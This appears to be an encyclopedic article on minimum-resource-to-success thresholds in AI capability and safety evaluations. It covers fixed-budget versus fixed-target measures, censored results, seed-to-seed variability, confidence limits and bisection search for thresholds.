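# Minimum-resource-to-success thresholds in AI capability and safety experiments

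## What does a minimum-resource threshold measure?

An AI evaluation tests what a model can do, or what a training method can make a model do. Most evaluators fix the budget, giving every model the same number of minutes, attempts or tokens (the short pieces of text that a language model reads and writes), and publish a score, such as the share of tasks solved. To find a minimum-resource-to-success threshold, evaluators instead fix what counts as success, such as solving 70% of the tasks, and look for the smallest budget that achieves it. The threshold is that budget, expressed as an amount such as two million tokens, 500 training examples or forty dollars.

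People who benchmark optimisation software have long argued over these two approaches, and much of the reasoning below comes from them. The question has become practical in AI because a modern model's score depends heavily on how much compute the evaluator allows. The cost of a capability also matters for safety, because more people can afford to bring out a dangerous skill for fifty dollars than for five million. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026), a study from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI, a government body that tests advanced models), points out that results at large budgets are informative about well-resourced actors, and results at small budgets about misuse by people with few resources.

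### One curve, two cuts

A capability curve plots a model's score against the amount of some resource. McFadyen and colleagues use test-time compute, the computation a trained model performs while working on a task, which they measure in tokens. They give the model a task and a large token allowance, and record the token count at which the run first reaches its final score. They treat the run's score as zero before that count and as the final score from then on, and average over all runs to get the capability curve. If four of five runs at a task succeed, after 1, 2, 4 and 8 million tokens, and the fifth fails, the curve rises to 20%, 40%, 60% and 80% at those four points and then stays flat.

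The fixed-budget score is the height of this curve at a chosen budget, and the threshold is the budget at which the curve reaches a chosen score. In the five-run example, a budget of 3 million tokens gives a score of 40%, and a target score of 60% gives a threshold of 4 million tokens.

Formally, let s(x) be the score that a model reaches with an amount x of the resource, and let τ (tau) be the target score. The fixed-budget score at budget b is just s(b). The threshold is

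T(τ) = min { x : s(x) ≥ τ },

the smallest amount at which the score is at least τ. If no amount reaches τ, the usual convention is to call the threshold infinite. (Mathematicians write "infimum" for "minimum" to cover resources that vary continuously. Tokens, examples and attempts come in whole numbers, so here it makes no difference.)

If more of the resource never lowers the score, then the score at budget b, s(b), is at least τ exactly when the threshold T(τ) is at most b. An ordinary fixed-budget score therefore bounds the threshold for any target score from one side. For example, a model that scores 45% with 100,000 tokens needs at most 100,000 tokens to reach 40% and more than 100,000 to reach 50%. The condition always holds for the curves that McFadyen and colleagues build from steps, because a success stays credited once it is achieved. It can fail for scores from separate runs at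 different budgets, and the same study cites earlier work in which longer runs made performance worse. A model may then pass at one budget and fail at a larger one, so the smallest passing budget no longer separates failure from success.

### When two curves cross

In a hypothetical comparison, Model A scores 40% with 10,000 tokens per task and gains 5 percentage points with every tenfold increase in tokens. Model B scores 10% with 10,000 tokens but gains 20 points with every tenfold increase.

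| Tokens per task | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 40% | 10% |
| 100,000 | 45% | 30% |
| 1 million | 50% | 50% |
| 10 million | 55% | 70% |

An evaluator who allows 100,000 tokens will correctly report that A is the better model, by 45% to 30%. It is equally correct to report that B needs fewer tokens to reach 55%, since it takes about 1.8 million, less than a fifth of the 10 million A needs.

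A threshold can rank a slow, strong model like B below A, and a fixed-budget score can rank it above. With a target of 45%, A needs 100,000 tokens and B about 560,000, so the threshold puts A ahead. With a budget of 10 million tokens, the fixed-budget score puts B ahead. The two models' curves cross at 1 million tokens and 50% success, so the ranking under either measure depends on whether the chosen target or budget is above or below that point. A single threshold or fixed-budget score does not show that the curves cross.

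Curves also cross in real data. *ScienceIDE* (2026) reports the cumulative success of fifteen agents (models that use tools to work through a task in many steps on their own) on scientific tasks over one hour. After ten minutes, OpenAI's Astra had reached 49.6% and Anthropic's Fable 25.9%. Fable overtook Astra at about the 31st minute and finished at 67.1%, against Astra's 63.1%. The ten-minute figures come from one-hour runs. An agent told it had only ten minutes might have worked differently, so the early part of such a curve is a somewhat unreliable guide to the results of a ten-minute test.

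*Budget Internalization* (2026) shows how training can produce a crossing. The paper studies fine-tuning, which is further training of an already trained model for a narrower purpose. In this case, the training rewarded correct answers to mathematics problems given within a fixed budget. The experiment covered six training conditions with three seeds each. A seed is the number that fixes the random choices in a training or evaluation run, and repeating the run with new seeds shows how much of a result is due to chance. In all eighteen runs, the fine-tuned model beat the original at low token budgets and lost to it at high ones, so testing only at low budgets would have shown an improvement every time.

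### The argument for fixing the target

The fullest case for the horizontal cut comes from COCO, a platform for comparing numerical optimisation algorithms. Such an algorithm searches for the lowest point of a function using only the function's values at the points it tries. Each point tried counts as one evaluation. Hansen, Auger and colleagues (2016) argue in *COCO* that the only measure with a general quantitative meaning is runtime, the number of evaluations an algorithm needs to reach a target value. Runtime in this sense is a minimum-resource threshold, with evaluations as the resource.

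Runtime has a true zero, so it lies on a ratio scale, like length or weight, and dividing one runtime by another gives a meaningful result, such as "seven times faster". Temperature in Celsius has no true zero, which is why 20 degrees is not twice as warm as 10. Finding that one algorithm reached a function value half the size of another's is much less informative than a ratio of runtimes, because the difficulty of halving the value depends on the function and the starting value, and nobody can tell in advance how great it will be.

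Hansen and colleagues also consider what happens when someone rescales the score. If g is any strictly increasing function, g(s(x)) ≥ g(τ) holds for exactly the same budgets as s(x) ≥ τ, so replacing s with g(s) leaves the threshold unchanged, provided the target is rescaled too. The ratio between two models' scores at a fixed budget does depend on the scale. Suppose that, at the same budget, one model answers 90% of questions correctly and another answers 99%. The second model is 1.1 times as accurate, makes a tenth as many errors, and has twice as many "nines" of reliability. The number of tokens needed to reach 99% is the same on all three scales.

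Some optimisation algorithms search differently when the values they receive are rescaled, so Hansen and colleagues limit the invariance claim to algorithms that do not. In AI evaluations, the invariance holds automatically if grading happens after the run, but it is doubtful if the model receives its numerical score partway through and can react to it.

The argument carries over imperfectly to AI benchmarks. The share of tasks solved is less arbitrary than the value of some mathematical function, and a model that solves 60% of tasks has solved twice as many as one that solves 30%. But the ratio depends on the mix of tasks. If evaluators add a hundred trivial tasks, which both models always solve, to a test of a hundred, the scores rise from 30% and 60% to 65% and 80%. The thresholds stay the same only if the evaluators also raise a target of 55% to 77.5%. If they leave it at 55%, a model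 needs to solve only 10% of the original tasks to reach it. Fixing the target moves the arbitrariness from the result to the choice of target, where readers can see it.

*COCO* (Hansen, Auger and colleagues, 2016), the paper that introduces the platform, acknowledges that targets put a burden on the benchmark designer, whereas raw scores leave readers with the nearly hopeless job of interpreting the values. The platform makes each choice of target matter less by using up to about 100 targets per problem instance, which is enough to more or less recover the performance curve. The companion paper on assessment, also titled *COCO*, offers a way to pick targets without much expertise. The designer chooses a few budgets and uses the results a reference algorithm achieves with each as the targets.

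A later survey, *Benchmarking in Optimization* (Bartz-Beielstein, Doerr and colleagues, 2020), is less partisan. It agrees that fixed-target results are easier to interpret, but notes that a fixed budget always yields a result, since every real computation stops somewhere. It adds that the best algorithm can depend on the budget. Algorithms that build an approximation of the function that is quick to compute tend to be chosen for small budgets, while evolution strategies, which breed solutions over many rounds, become more competitive at medium and large ones. The survey therefore recommends choosing between the two views according to the application, with the whole curve as a third option. The case for using the whole curve is stronger because, as *Pareto-Optimal Anytime Algorithms via Bayesian Racing* (2026) points out, people often compare algorithms before they know what budget they will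 have in use. Evaluators trying to anticipate misuse are nearly always in that position.

### Saturated scores and censored thresholds

If the budget is too generous, a model solves every task before using it up, and the score saturates, so a better model can't score higher. AISI's evaluators had this problem when estimating recent models' time horizons on cyberattack tasks. A time horizon is the length of task, measured in skilled human working time, that a model completes at a stated success rate. The evaluators allow 2.5 million tokens per task. *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that without this cap, success rates are too high to calculate a time horizon. AISI keeps the cap and acknowledges that it understates what the models can do. Even with the cap, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview solved all six of the longest tasks on every attempt. *AI R&D-relevant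 model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), from the research nonprofit METR, describes the abilities that bear on AI research as "getting harder to measure".

A threshold can still distinguish two models that both get full marks, if one needs 5 million tokens to do so and the other needs 500,000. It is less informative for weak models. When no run reaches the target within the largest budget tried, the experimenter knows only that the threshold lies above that budget. Statisticians call such a value censored. In a medical trial, for example, if a patient is alive when the study ends, their survival time is known only to exceed the length of the study.

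*On the Trainability of Masked Diffusion Language Models via Blockwise Locality* (2026) compares how much training compute various models need to reach preset targets, such as 95% accuracy at Sudoku. If a model hasn't reached the target by a set limit, such as 2 million training steps, the paper plots the compute used up to that limit and marks the point with a triangle to show that it is a lower bound on the compute needed.

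The triangle distinguishes a model that failed from one that succeeded just as it reached the limit. Suppose models A and B from the table have a target of 70% and a limit of 10 million tokens. B's threshold is 10 million, and A's is "more than 10 million". An analyst who drops the "more than" will report a tie, although A's curve reaches 70% only at 10 billion tokens. Leaving out failed runs is no better, because the average then covers only the successes. Some optimisation researchers enter each failed run at ten times the budget limit, as Bartz-Beielstein and colleagues describe. This penalises failure, but the factor of ten is a convention rather than a measured value.

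A censored threshold, where the tested method did not reach the target at any budget up to the limit, is still evidence. How reassuring it is depends on how the limit compares with the resources available to a determined user.

### Other ways to summarise the curve

One alternative is to keep raising the budget until the score stops improving, then report the plateau score. This is sensible when the curve flattens early. McFadyen and colleagues treat a curve as nearly flat when its growth over the last doubling of the budget, converted to a tenfold increase, is below one percentage point. On HealthBench, a benchmark of medical conversations, the scores of all six of their models had leveled off within the usual 16,000 tokens. On TerminalBench, where models carry out tasks at a computer's command line, all six scores were still rising at 10 million tokens, so there was no plateau to report.

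When the curves don't flatten, an evaluator can report their slopes, which are 5 points per tenfold increase in spending for model A and 20 for model B. The slope helps predict how much the next tenfold increase would add. It doesn't show how high the scores are, however, since a model that climbs from 1% to 21% has the same slope as one that climbs from 60% to 80% over the same increase in spending.

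METR's time horizon is the best-known alternative to a threshold and is easy to confuse with one. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa, West et al., 2025) defines the 50% time horizon as the time humans typically take to complete tasks that a model completes half the time. Both measures fix a success rate, but a time horizon is the greatest task length, in human time, that a model can manage at that rate, regardless of the resources it uses, while a threshold is the least resources a model needs to reach that rate on a given task or set of tasks.

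Minutes form a ratio scale, but a tenfold increase in an AI's time horizon does not always represent the same gain in capability. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, re-estimated the horizons of 26 AI systems on 228 tasks without assuming that difficulty for an AI rises evenly with the logarithm of human time. Difficulty hardly rose between tasks that take humans 2 minutes and tasks that take them 30. Raising a horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. Similarly, a model that reaches a threshold's target with a seventh of the tokens another model needs is not necessarily seven times as capable.

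Other measures compare the model's curve with a human one. The expenditure horizon is the largest budget at which an agent does at least as well as a person with the same budget. It suits many current research tasks, where agents do better with little money and people do better with a lot. Once agents are ahead at every budget, the horizon has no finite value.

A single threshold fully measures progress between models only in a special case. Suppose a new model does with x tokens what the old one did with k times as many, at every budget: s_new(x) = s_old(kx). On a logarithmic axis, the whole curve then shifts left without changing shape. Every threshold falls by the same factor k, so comparing one threshold from each model is enough to describe the change. But this shift cannot raise the ceiling, so if the old model levels off at 60%, the new one must too. Once a new model reaches scores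 that the old one could not reach with any number of tokens, no single k describes the change. A threshold for 50% might then show a modest reduction in tokens, while the important change is that the new model can reach 80%.

The evidence suggests that this is normal. McFadyen and colleagues compared successive Claude Opus and GPT models, task by task, on five benchmarks, and a wider set of models on AISI's cyber tasks. They separated the gains into reach (which tasks a model can solve in at least two of five runs), reliability (how often it solves those tasks) and efficiency (how many tokens it uses on them). Reach improved on all six benchmarks, and reliability improved on all except HealthBench. Newer models used fewer tokens on four of the six, with no clear change on FrontierMath, a set of research-level mathematics problems, or on the expert questions of Humanity's Last Exam. The general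 picture was the same when they repeated the analysis on only the tasks that every model could solve, which excluded newly solvable, harder tasks that might have hidden token savings.

The objection is sound against a single threshold at an easy target. It is weaker against thresholds at several targets, because these also show greater reach. The new model has a number for the 80% target, where the old model's entry is censored. For someone watching for dangerous capabilities, that new number may be the most useful entry in the table. Much the same objection applies to a single fixed-budget score. In *Implications of Large-Scale Test-Time Compute*, a talk at the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning, Brown argues that single-number benchmarks obscure trends in both capability and safety, and proposes curves of performance against compute instead.

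### What goes on the horizontal axis

Most of the examples so far measure thresholds in tokens, but researchers can also use other resources. A training-compute threshold is the amount of compute a developer needs to train a model that has some ability. A threshold in training examples is the amount of data needed to bring out a skill or an unwanted habit, often in fine-tuning. A model-size threshold is the size of the smallest model that can do the job, measured in parameters (the adjustable numbers inside the network), and it roughly indicates what hardware the model needs. Finding any of these thresholds takes a lot of compute, because each new point on the curve usually requires another training run.

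At test time, one long run also provides results for every smaller token budget, subject to the caution about runs read off early. Attempts are another unit, practical when a person or a program can identify the successful one. Counting them leads to the expected cost per success, which is the cost of all attempts divided by the number that succeed. Money combines all these resources into one unit, and it is what a buyer or an attacker cares about. But a threshold in dollars falls whenever prices fall, even if the model has not changed.

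The choice of unit can change a comparison considerably. In *ScienceIDE*, Fable used on average 6.2 times as many output tokens per task as Astra, cost 2.2 times as much, and took 1.8 times as long. These are averages over whole tasks, not thresholds, but thresholds can differ between units in the same way. Bartz-Beielstein and colleagues recommend that optimisation researchers report both the number of evaluations, which does not depend on the computer, and the processor time, which is closer to what the user pays. Tokens are similar to evaluations in this respect, and dollars to processor time.

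A threshold applies to a particular model tested with a particular procedure, so everything except the resource being measured has to stay fixed. That includes the elicitation, which is the prompting, tools, tuning or fine-tuning used to bring out what a model can do. In the experiments of McFadyen and colleagues, letting models resubmit answers to Humanity's Last Exam added about 25 points when the models learned whether each answer was right, and about 9 when they did not.

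Chance also affects the two cuts differently. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide to reinforcement learning, works with scores that vary between seeds by a standard deviation of about 5 percentage points. At that level of noise, establishing a real 5-point difference between two methods takes 16 seeds for each, and a 2-point difference takes about 99. An error in the score causes a larger error in the threshold when the curve is flatter. A score that is 5 points too low raises the apparent threshold by a factor of 1.8 for model B and by a factor of 10 for model A, which has the flatter curve. However, a flatter curve also makes a fixed-budget score less sensitive to the exact budget.

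Optimisation researchers account for chance by specifying a probability of success as well as a target and a budget. *Pareto-Optimal Anytime Algorithms via Bayesian Racing* describes their standard tool, the empirical attainment function, which estimates the probability that an algorithm reaches a given value or better within a given budget. By this measure, the five runs described at the beginning give a smallest budget of 4 million tokens if three runs in five must succeed, and 8 million if four in five must. When a model's runs differ, "the smallest budget that succeeds" has no definite value unless the required probability is stated.

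## How many runs must succeed before a budget counts as enough?

A researcher who says that an ability "reliably appears" after fine-tuning on 500 examples has to state two probabilities: how often a trained model must succeed, and what share of training runs must produce such a model. Even if one fine-tuned model solves a problem in 80% of repeated tries, training again on the same 500 examples with a new seed produces a different model, which might solve it in only 5%.

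In symbols, let p(x) be the probability that a fresh training run with an amount x of the resource yields a model whose score, averaged over repeated tries, is at least the target τ. If q is the required share of runs, the threshold is

T(τ, q) = min { x : p(x) ≥ q }.

An evaluator might require success on 80% of tries (τ) in 90% of training runs (q). Several of the papers below state τ precisely, but readers have to infer q from how each paper treats its random seeds.

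### Training seeds and evaluation seeds

*Projected Distillation* (2026) distinguishes training seeds, which each produce a different model, from evaluation seeds, which determine the answers sampled from a finished model. Three training seeds of its method scored 74.9%, 31.1% and 68.8% on MATH-500, a set of mathematics problems. Sampling new answers from a single finished model typically changed the score by about 0.6 points. With a target of 60%, two of the three runs succeed and one falls far short. A researcher who trained only the failed model could not learn by retesting it that other training seeds reach the target.

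The gap is sometimes smaller. In *Consensus as Privileged Context for Label-Free Self-Distillation* (2026), scores varied by a standard deviation of 0.3 points across three training runs, and by 0.2 to 1.2 points when the same models answered again.

Evaluation noise can account for most of the variation in pass/fail verdicts. In *Memory or a Clock?*, Reveron-Fonseca (2026) trained small agents to find and pick up a red ball in a simulated grid world. An agent counted as having "acquired" the task once it succeeded on at least 75% of 32 test maps at two checks in a row. Of 30 agents with a memory, 26 passed. Reveron-Fonseca then replayed the saved models three more times, changing only the random choice of actions, and the verdict changed for 8 of the 30. He estimated that evaluation noise caused 76% of the variation in the verdict, though with large uncertainty. Noise caused only 16% of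 the variation in the agents' final success rate.

With so few maps, an agent whose true rate is near 75% can pass or fail by luck. Reveron-Fonseca calculates that detecting a 10-point difference in the share of seeds that acquire the task would take 93 seeds, or 46 if the experimenter evaluates each run three times. Detecting a 10-point difference in final success takes 11 seeds, and repeated evaluation only lowers that to 9. Threshold experiments score every run as a pass or a fail, so experimenters should test each trained model extensively, especially because one wrong result can send a search for the threshold in the wrong direction.

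### One table, five thresholds

Suppose an experimenter trains a model with five seeds at each of five budgets and tests each resulting model well enough to determine whether it passes.

| Training examples | Seed 1 | Seed 2 | Seed 3 | Seed 4 | Seed 5 | Passes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | fail | pass | fail | fail | fail | 1 of 5 |
| 200 | fail | pass | pass | fail | fail | 2 of 5 |
| 400 | pass | pass | pass | fail | fail | 3 of 5 |
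| 800 | pass | pass | pass | pass | fail | 4 of 5 |
| 1,600 | pass | pass | pass | pass | pass | 5 of 5 |

If five seeds have thresholds of 400, 100, 200, 800 and 1,600 examples, the overall threshold depends on how many of them must pass. It is 100 if one seed is enough, 400 if the median seed must pass, 800 if four of the five must pass, and 1,600 if all five must. The experimenter could also report the mean of the five thresholds, 620, although no seed was tested at that budget.

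Now suppose seed 5 had still failed at 1,600. The any-seed, median and four-of-five thresholds would stay the same, and the all-seeds threshold would become "more than 1,600". The mean could no longer be calculated, because seed 5's value would be censored. An experimenter who dropped that seed and averaged the other four would report 375, which is lower than the original mean even though the results are worse.

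The any-seed and all-seeds rules also depend on the number of seeds. If each run at some budget has a 20% chance of success, at least one of 3 runs succeeds 49% of the time, and at least one of 15 succeeds 96% of the time. If each run has a 90% chance, 3 runs all succeed 73% of the time, but 20 runs all succeed only 12% of the time. Adding seeds therefore lowers the any-seed threshold and raises the all-seeds threshold, even when the model and task stay the same.

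Ebrahimi, Defferrard and colleagues (2026), in *On the "Induction Bias" in Sequence Models*, measure how many examples a network needs to learn tasks such as adding a series of numbers modulo 5. They define their threshold as the smallest sample that teaches the task "reliably", but they accept a sample size if any one of 15 runs succeeds, using three learning rates (how strongly each training step changes the model) with five seeds each. Keeping the best learning rate is ordinary tuning that anyone can copy, but keeping the best seed relies on luck, so someone who trains once will often need more data than the paper reports. The rule does suit the paper's aim, a rough lower bound on the data required, and some of the differences it reports are too large for the rule to explain. For example, transformers, the type of network behind most language models, needed 1,700 examples to learn to add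 series of up to 20 numbers when they wrote out the partial sums after reading the whole series, but 2 million when they had to give each partial sum as its number arrived.

In *How Much Information Can We Fit inside a Transformer?*, Basareh, Sanjay and colleagues (2026) average the threshold across seeds. They look for the narrowest network that can memorise a set of invented facts, where width is how many numbers the network uses to represent each token. For 90 facts, one architecture needed widths of 3, 4 and 2 under three seeds, so the mean is 3, the any-seed threshold is 2 and the all-seeds threshold is 4. At six of the eight dataset sizes, all three seeds agreed, so all three rules give the same threshold. The seeds disagreed more when Basareh and colleagues searched instead for the largest set of facts that a two-layer network could memorise, with results ranging from 990 to 2,010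 facts. In the width experiments, the reported means also partly reflect the any-seed rule, because the search picks training settings mainly by the smallest width that any seed achieves.

A median is misleading when it covers only the seeds that succeeded. Reveron-Fonseca tested one agent whose memory he erased at every step and another that received its last four observations and a clock. Among successful seeds, the first agent acquired the task after a median of 240,000 steps and the second after 270,000. But the first succeeded in only 2 of 20 seeds, compared with 5 of 10 for the second. Over all 20 seeds, the first agent's median is censored at the 300,000-step limit.

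### What a clean record supports

If each run succeeds independently with probability p, all n runs succeed with probability pⁿ. When all n succeed, the 95% lower confidence limit on p is 0.05^(1/n), the value at which that result would occur only 5% of the time.

| Successes without a failure | Success probability supported at 95% confidence |
|---|---|
| 1 of 1 | above 5% |
| 3 of 3 | above 37% |
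| 5 of 5 | above 55% |
| 10 of 10 | above 74% |
| 29 of 29 | above 90% |
| 59 of 59 | above 95% |

A budget that succeeds in three out of three runs, a common standard of evidence in machine learning, could still fail in nearly two runs out of three. Claiming 95% reliability requires 59 successes in a row, or 93 runs in total if one fails. These figures use one-sided limits. The two-sided intervals that statistical software usually prints are wider, and for three successes in three runs they start at a 29% success rate.

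The same arithmetic applies to failures. Three failures in three runs are consistent with a success probability of up to 63%, and ten failures in ten runs with one of up to 26%. So if a developer fine-tunes three models on some suspect data and none of them develops a dangerous behavior, the behavior could still appear in most runs.

In *Irreducible Supervision Enables Compositional Generalization in Post-Training* (2026), scores from one seed seemed to stall as the amount of supervision rose from 100 to 200, then jump at 250. Adding two more seeds removed the stall from the average curve. Two of the 24 runs failed to learn, both at 100 or below, and every run at 150 or above succeeded. The paper describes 150 as a more reliable setting but notes that three seeds per level are too few to estimate a failure rate precisely.

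Even 10 or 20 runs per budget can be too few to tell neighbouring budgets apart. *Learning and Generating Time Trajectories of Multidimensional Stochastic Processes* (2026) tried networks of four widths. On a two-dimensional problem, 7 of 10 runs succeeded at width 30, 7 of 10 at width 50, 16 of 20 at width 75 and 8 of 10 at width 110. The 95% confidence interval is 35% to 93% for 7 of 10 and 56% to 94% for 16 of 20, so an experimenter who requires 80% success cannot tell which of these widths is enough. The paper therefore does not name a minimum width. On a three-dimensional problem, successes rose from 2 of 10 at width 30 to 18 of 20 at width 75. Those intervals (3% to 56% and 68% to 99%) do not overlap, so the wider network is more reliable on this problem.

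### Two peaks at one scale

The choice of rule matters for some abilities because scores from different seeds fall into two groups instead of being nearly the same. Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2026) studied this in *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* by training the same models many times, with hundreds of seeds at each model size for their simplest tasks.

In one of these tasks, a small transformer learns to count from one number to another in sequences of up to 30 items and is then tested on sequences of 60. In the other, it learns to add numbers of up to 35 digits and is tested on 40. Zhao and colleagues varied either the number of layers or the width, and used 250 seeds per size for counting and 200 for addition. At many sizes, one group of models did well on the longer sequences and another failed, with few in between.

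A scaling curve drawn from one seed at each size can therefore take almost any shape. On the counting task, seed 93 gave a curve that stayed low and then leapt, the pattern researchers call emergence, while seed 205 gave a nearly straight climb. Zhao and colleagues picked these two as the extremes of 250 seeds, but they used the same data and settings for both. A leap appears when the run at one size happens to land in the failing group and the run at the next size lands in the successful one. Using the same seed at every size doesn't connect the runs, because the starting weights it produces in a small network have no meaningful relation to those it produces in a larger one, so each point on the curve is a separate random draw.

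On the addition task, the most common score jumped sharply at a certain size. The share of runs above 20% accuracy and the average score of those runs mostly rose gradually through the same range. However, highly successful runs appeared all at once between two and three layers, at a size where most seeds still failed. The any-seed and median rules therefore give different thresholds, both legitimate. The first is roughly the size of the smallest model that can learn the task at all, and the second is the size at which learning becomes more likely than not.

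The two groups remained when Zhao and colleagues repeated the analysis with a continuous measure of error, based on the token in each sequence that the model predicts worst. This suggests that the groups are not just a result of exact-match scoring, which gives no credit for a nearly correct answer. The finding is relevant to the dispute over whether emergence can be predicted.

Their experiments with language models used MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering many subjects. They replaced the last attention layer and the output layer of Qwen2.5, an openly available model, with random values, then trained it further on a mixture of news and MMLU questions, with 80 seeds for each mixture. When MMLU made up 5% of the mixture, most copies of the 0.5-billion-parameter model scored near zero because they did not produce a valid answer choice. At 10%, the seeds split into one group near zero and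 another at or above 25%, the score expected from guessing. Above 20%, all 80 scored at about the guessing level or higher. The 1.5-billion-parameter model did so with every seed at 10%. Much of the difference in scores came from whether the models had learned the answer format rather than from what they knew.

The last task was forming English questions. To turn "the dog that can't swim can run" into a question, a speaker moves the second auxiliary verb, "can", to the front. A model that has learned to move the first one instead will produce "can't the dog that swim can run?" Zhao and colleagues varied the share of training sentences that favour the correct rule, again with 80 seeds. At 10%, some seeds scored 0% on sentences that tell the two rules apart, and others scored between 80% and 100%. Even when all the relevant sentences favoured the correct rule, some seeds learned the wrong one.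 The all-seeds threshold for this skill is therefore censored at the top of the range, although the any-seed threshold is low.

Success can also become less likely as the resource grows. In the counting task, widening the network first lowered the average accuracy and then raised it. The successful runs improved throughout, and the average dipped only because fewer runs succeeded.

### Why the onset is random

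*Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns* (Baherwani, Chen and colleagues, 2026) looked for the cause using Pythia, a family of language models whose developers saved copies throughout training. The study used five sizes, from 14 million to 410 million parameters, with ten seeds each. In the main test, the model reads a sequence of numbers and then the same sequence again without its last item. It succeeds if the missing item is its most likely next token.

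At the smaller sizes, some runs never learned to do this. At 160 million and 410 million parameters, all ten did. Larger models learned it earlier on average, but the timing still varied considerably between seeds of the same size. Within a run, the probability the model assigned to the right answer stayed very small, then rose sharply between one checkpoint and the next.

The jump coincided with a change in attention. A transformer's attention heads determine how much the model draws on each earlier token when it predicts the next one. Before the jump, the relevant heads spread their weight almost evenly. Afterwards, one concentrated on the previous token and another on the item to be copied. To test whether this change caused the improvement, Baherwani and colleagues took the attention patterns of up to 16 heads from the version of the model saved just after the jump and inserted them into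 the version saved just before it. This closed most of the performance gap between the two versions. They found similar jumps in three other skills, including continuing a numbered list.

Baherwani and colleagues also trained small transformers on artificial tasks for which they knew the correct attention pattern. One model had made almost no progress after 10,000 steps, but it learned the task in under 1,000 when they nudged its attention towards the correct pattern. Models with more heads also learned better. The researchers suggest that each head searches for the pattern separately, so more heads give more chances of finding it. This would explain why success depends partly on luck and why larger models do better, but it remains a hypothesis.

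The Pythia models are small, the skills are elementary, and most of the tests used a single prompt. All ten models with 410 million parameters succeeded on a single prompt, which supports a success probability above 74% on that prompt. When Baherwani and colleagues tried several copying prompts, only seven of the ten models solved them all, which supports a probability above about 39%.

### Reporting the probability itself

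When some seeds succeed and others fail, the average score describes almost none of the runs. In the hardest setting of *Teach it to stop, not just to click* (2026), about 40% of training runs scored near 0.09 and 60% near 0.80, for a mean of roughly 0.52, though ten runs are only modest evidence that the scores form two clusters. *Reinforcement Learning for Symbolic Equation Solving* (2026) reports a similar split better, stating that 6 of 8 runs escaped an early dead end and giving the average for those six separately (0.83).

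The most useful result to report is the success probability at each budget, with its confidence interval and the typical score of the successful runs. Readers can then apply the success probability q they need. A company that can afford to train only once may want 95%. If each run at a given budget succeeds only 10% of the time, someone who can train 20 models and keep the best still has an 88% chance of at least one success.

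A stricter q requires a larger budget, especially when the probability of success rises slowly as the budget grows. *The Ball and the Box* (2026) calculates this effect for networks that compute many logical conjunctions at once. Reaching 99% success takes 2.2 times the width at the centre of the transition from failure to success for its smallest problems, but only 1.22 times for its largest. If training behaved like this in general, the choice of q would matter less for large models, but the result comes from one mathematically tractable construction.

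### When nobody can afford a second run

Many claims about a frontier model can be tested without repeating its pretraining. Everyone who uses a released model gets the same weights, so a claim about what that model can do with two million tokens requires repeating only the evaluation with different seeds. A claim about fine-tuning it also requires repeating the fine-tuning with different seeds, which is usually affordable. Claims about the training compute or model size that an ability requires are harder to test, because a large developer will not pretrain a frontier model ten times to get better statistics. A single successful run supports a success probability above 5%, and the resulting threshold is best read as one draw.

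Repeating only the last stage of training is a partial remedy. *MLToolBench* (2026) did this for a 35-billion-parameter model, running reinforcement learning with three seeds from one shared starting point, and found standard deviations of 0.6 to 1.0 points. But this test doesn't capture the randomness in the training that produced the starting point. *GSLM2* (2026), which trains speech models in two stages, attributes between 67% and 98% of the training variance to the earlier stage, depending on the benchmark. The layer replacement that Zhao and colleagues used on Qwen2.5 adds more randomness at low cost, but it also leaves most of the chance effects of the original pretraining in place.

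Developers can also measure the spread on smaller models. Coding benchmark scores in *Correctness vs Efficiency* (2026) varied across three seeds by about 0.7 to 1.0 points at 7 billion parameters and by at most about half a point at 32 billion. Large models may still need repeats, because these are average scores on skills the models already had. The splits that Zhao and colleagues found occur near the size or amount of data at which a skill first appears, which is where a threshold lies.

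Reducing the randomness sometimes takes fewer resources than averaging over it. Basareh and colleagues found that unlucky batches of training data were inflating their thresholds. When they gave the network every fact at every step, the smallest workable width fell and results varied less between seeds. Verma (2026), in *Practical Lessons from Reinforcement Learning Post-Training: What Broke & Why*, reports that storing a model's weights at lower precision cut the spread between seeds to about a third, and the number of seeds needed for one comparison from 56 to about 7. Verma accepts a single seed for quantities that one run measures many times, such as processing speed, but not for any claim that a method works consistently from run to run.

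## How is the threshold found by bisection?

Testing every budget on a fine grid reveals the whole success curve, but it spends most runs on budgets that plainly fail or plainly pass. Bisection avoids many of those runs by using each result to choose the next budget. The experimenter first settles the target score, the rule for when a budget passes (such as two successes in three runs), the largest affordable budget and the precision needed. The search then has two stages:

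1. Test a starting budget. If it fails, keep doubling it until a budget passes. If it passes, keep halving it until a budget fails. The largest failing budget and the smallest passing one are the ends of the bracket, the interval that should contain the threshold.
2. Test the midpoint of the bracket on a logarithmic scale, which is the square root of the product of the two ends. If it passes, it becomes the new upper end, and if it fails, the new lower end. Repeat until the bracket is narrow enough.

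If the largest feasible budget fails, the threshold is censored. Here is a search for the number of training examples a skill requires, with three runs at each budget.

| Examples tested | Result | Bracket | Upper end ÷ lower end | Runs so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | fail | above 100 | | 3 |
| 200 | fail | above 200 | | 6 |
| 400 | fail | above 400 | | 9 |
| 800 | pass | 400 to 800 | 2.00 | 12 |
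| 566 | fail | 566 to 800 | 1.41 | 15 |
| 673 | pass | 566 to 673 | 1.19 | 18 |

The search takes 18 runs, or as few as 12 if the experimenter skips the third run whenever the first two agree. Each midpoint test reduces the ratio between the ends to its square root, so one more test would bring the ratio to 1.09. A grid from 100 to 800 with the same final spacing takes 39 runs, three at each of 13 budgets. Bisection saves more than half of the runs but only about 40% of the compute (if a run's compute is proportional to its number of examples), because the budgets it skips are mostly small.

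The grid's 39 runs can all go at once, whereas bisection takes six rounds. An experimenter with spare computers can compromise by testing several budgets at once. For example, once the bracket is 400 to 800, testing 476, 566 and 673 together means testing one more budget than bisection would, but it saves a round.

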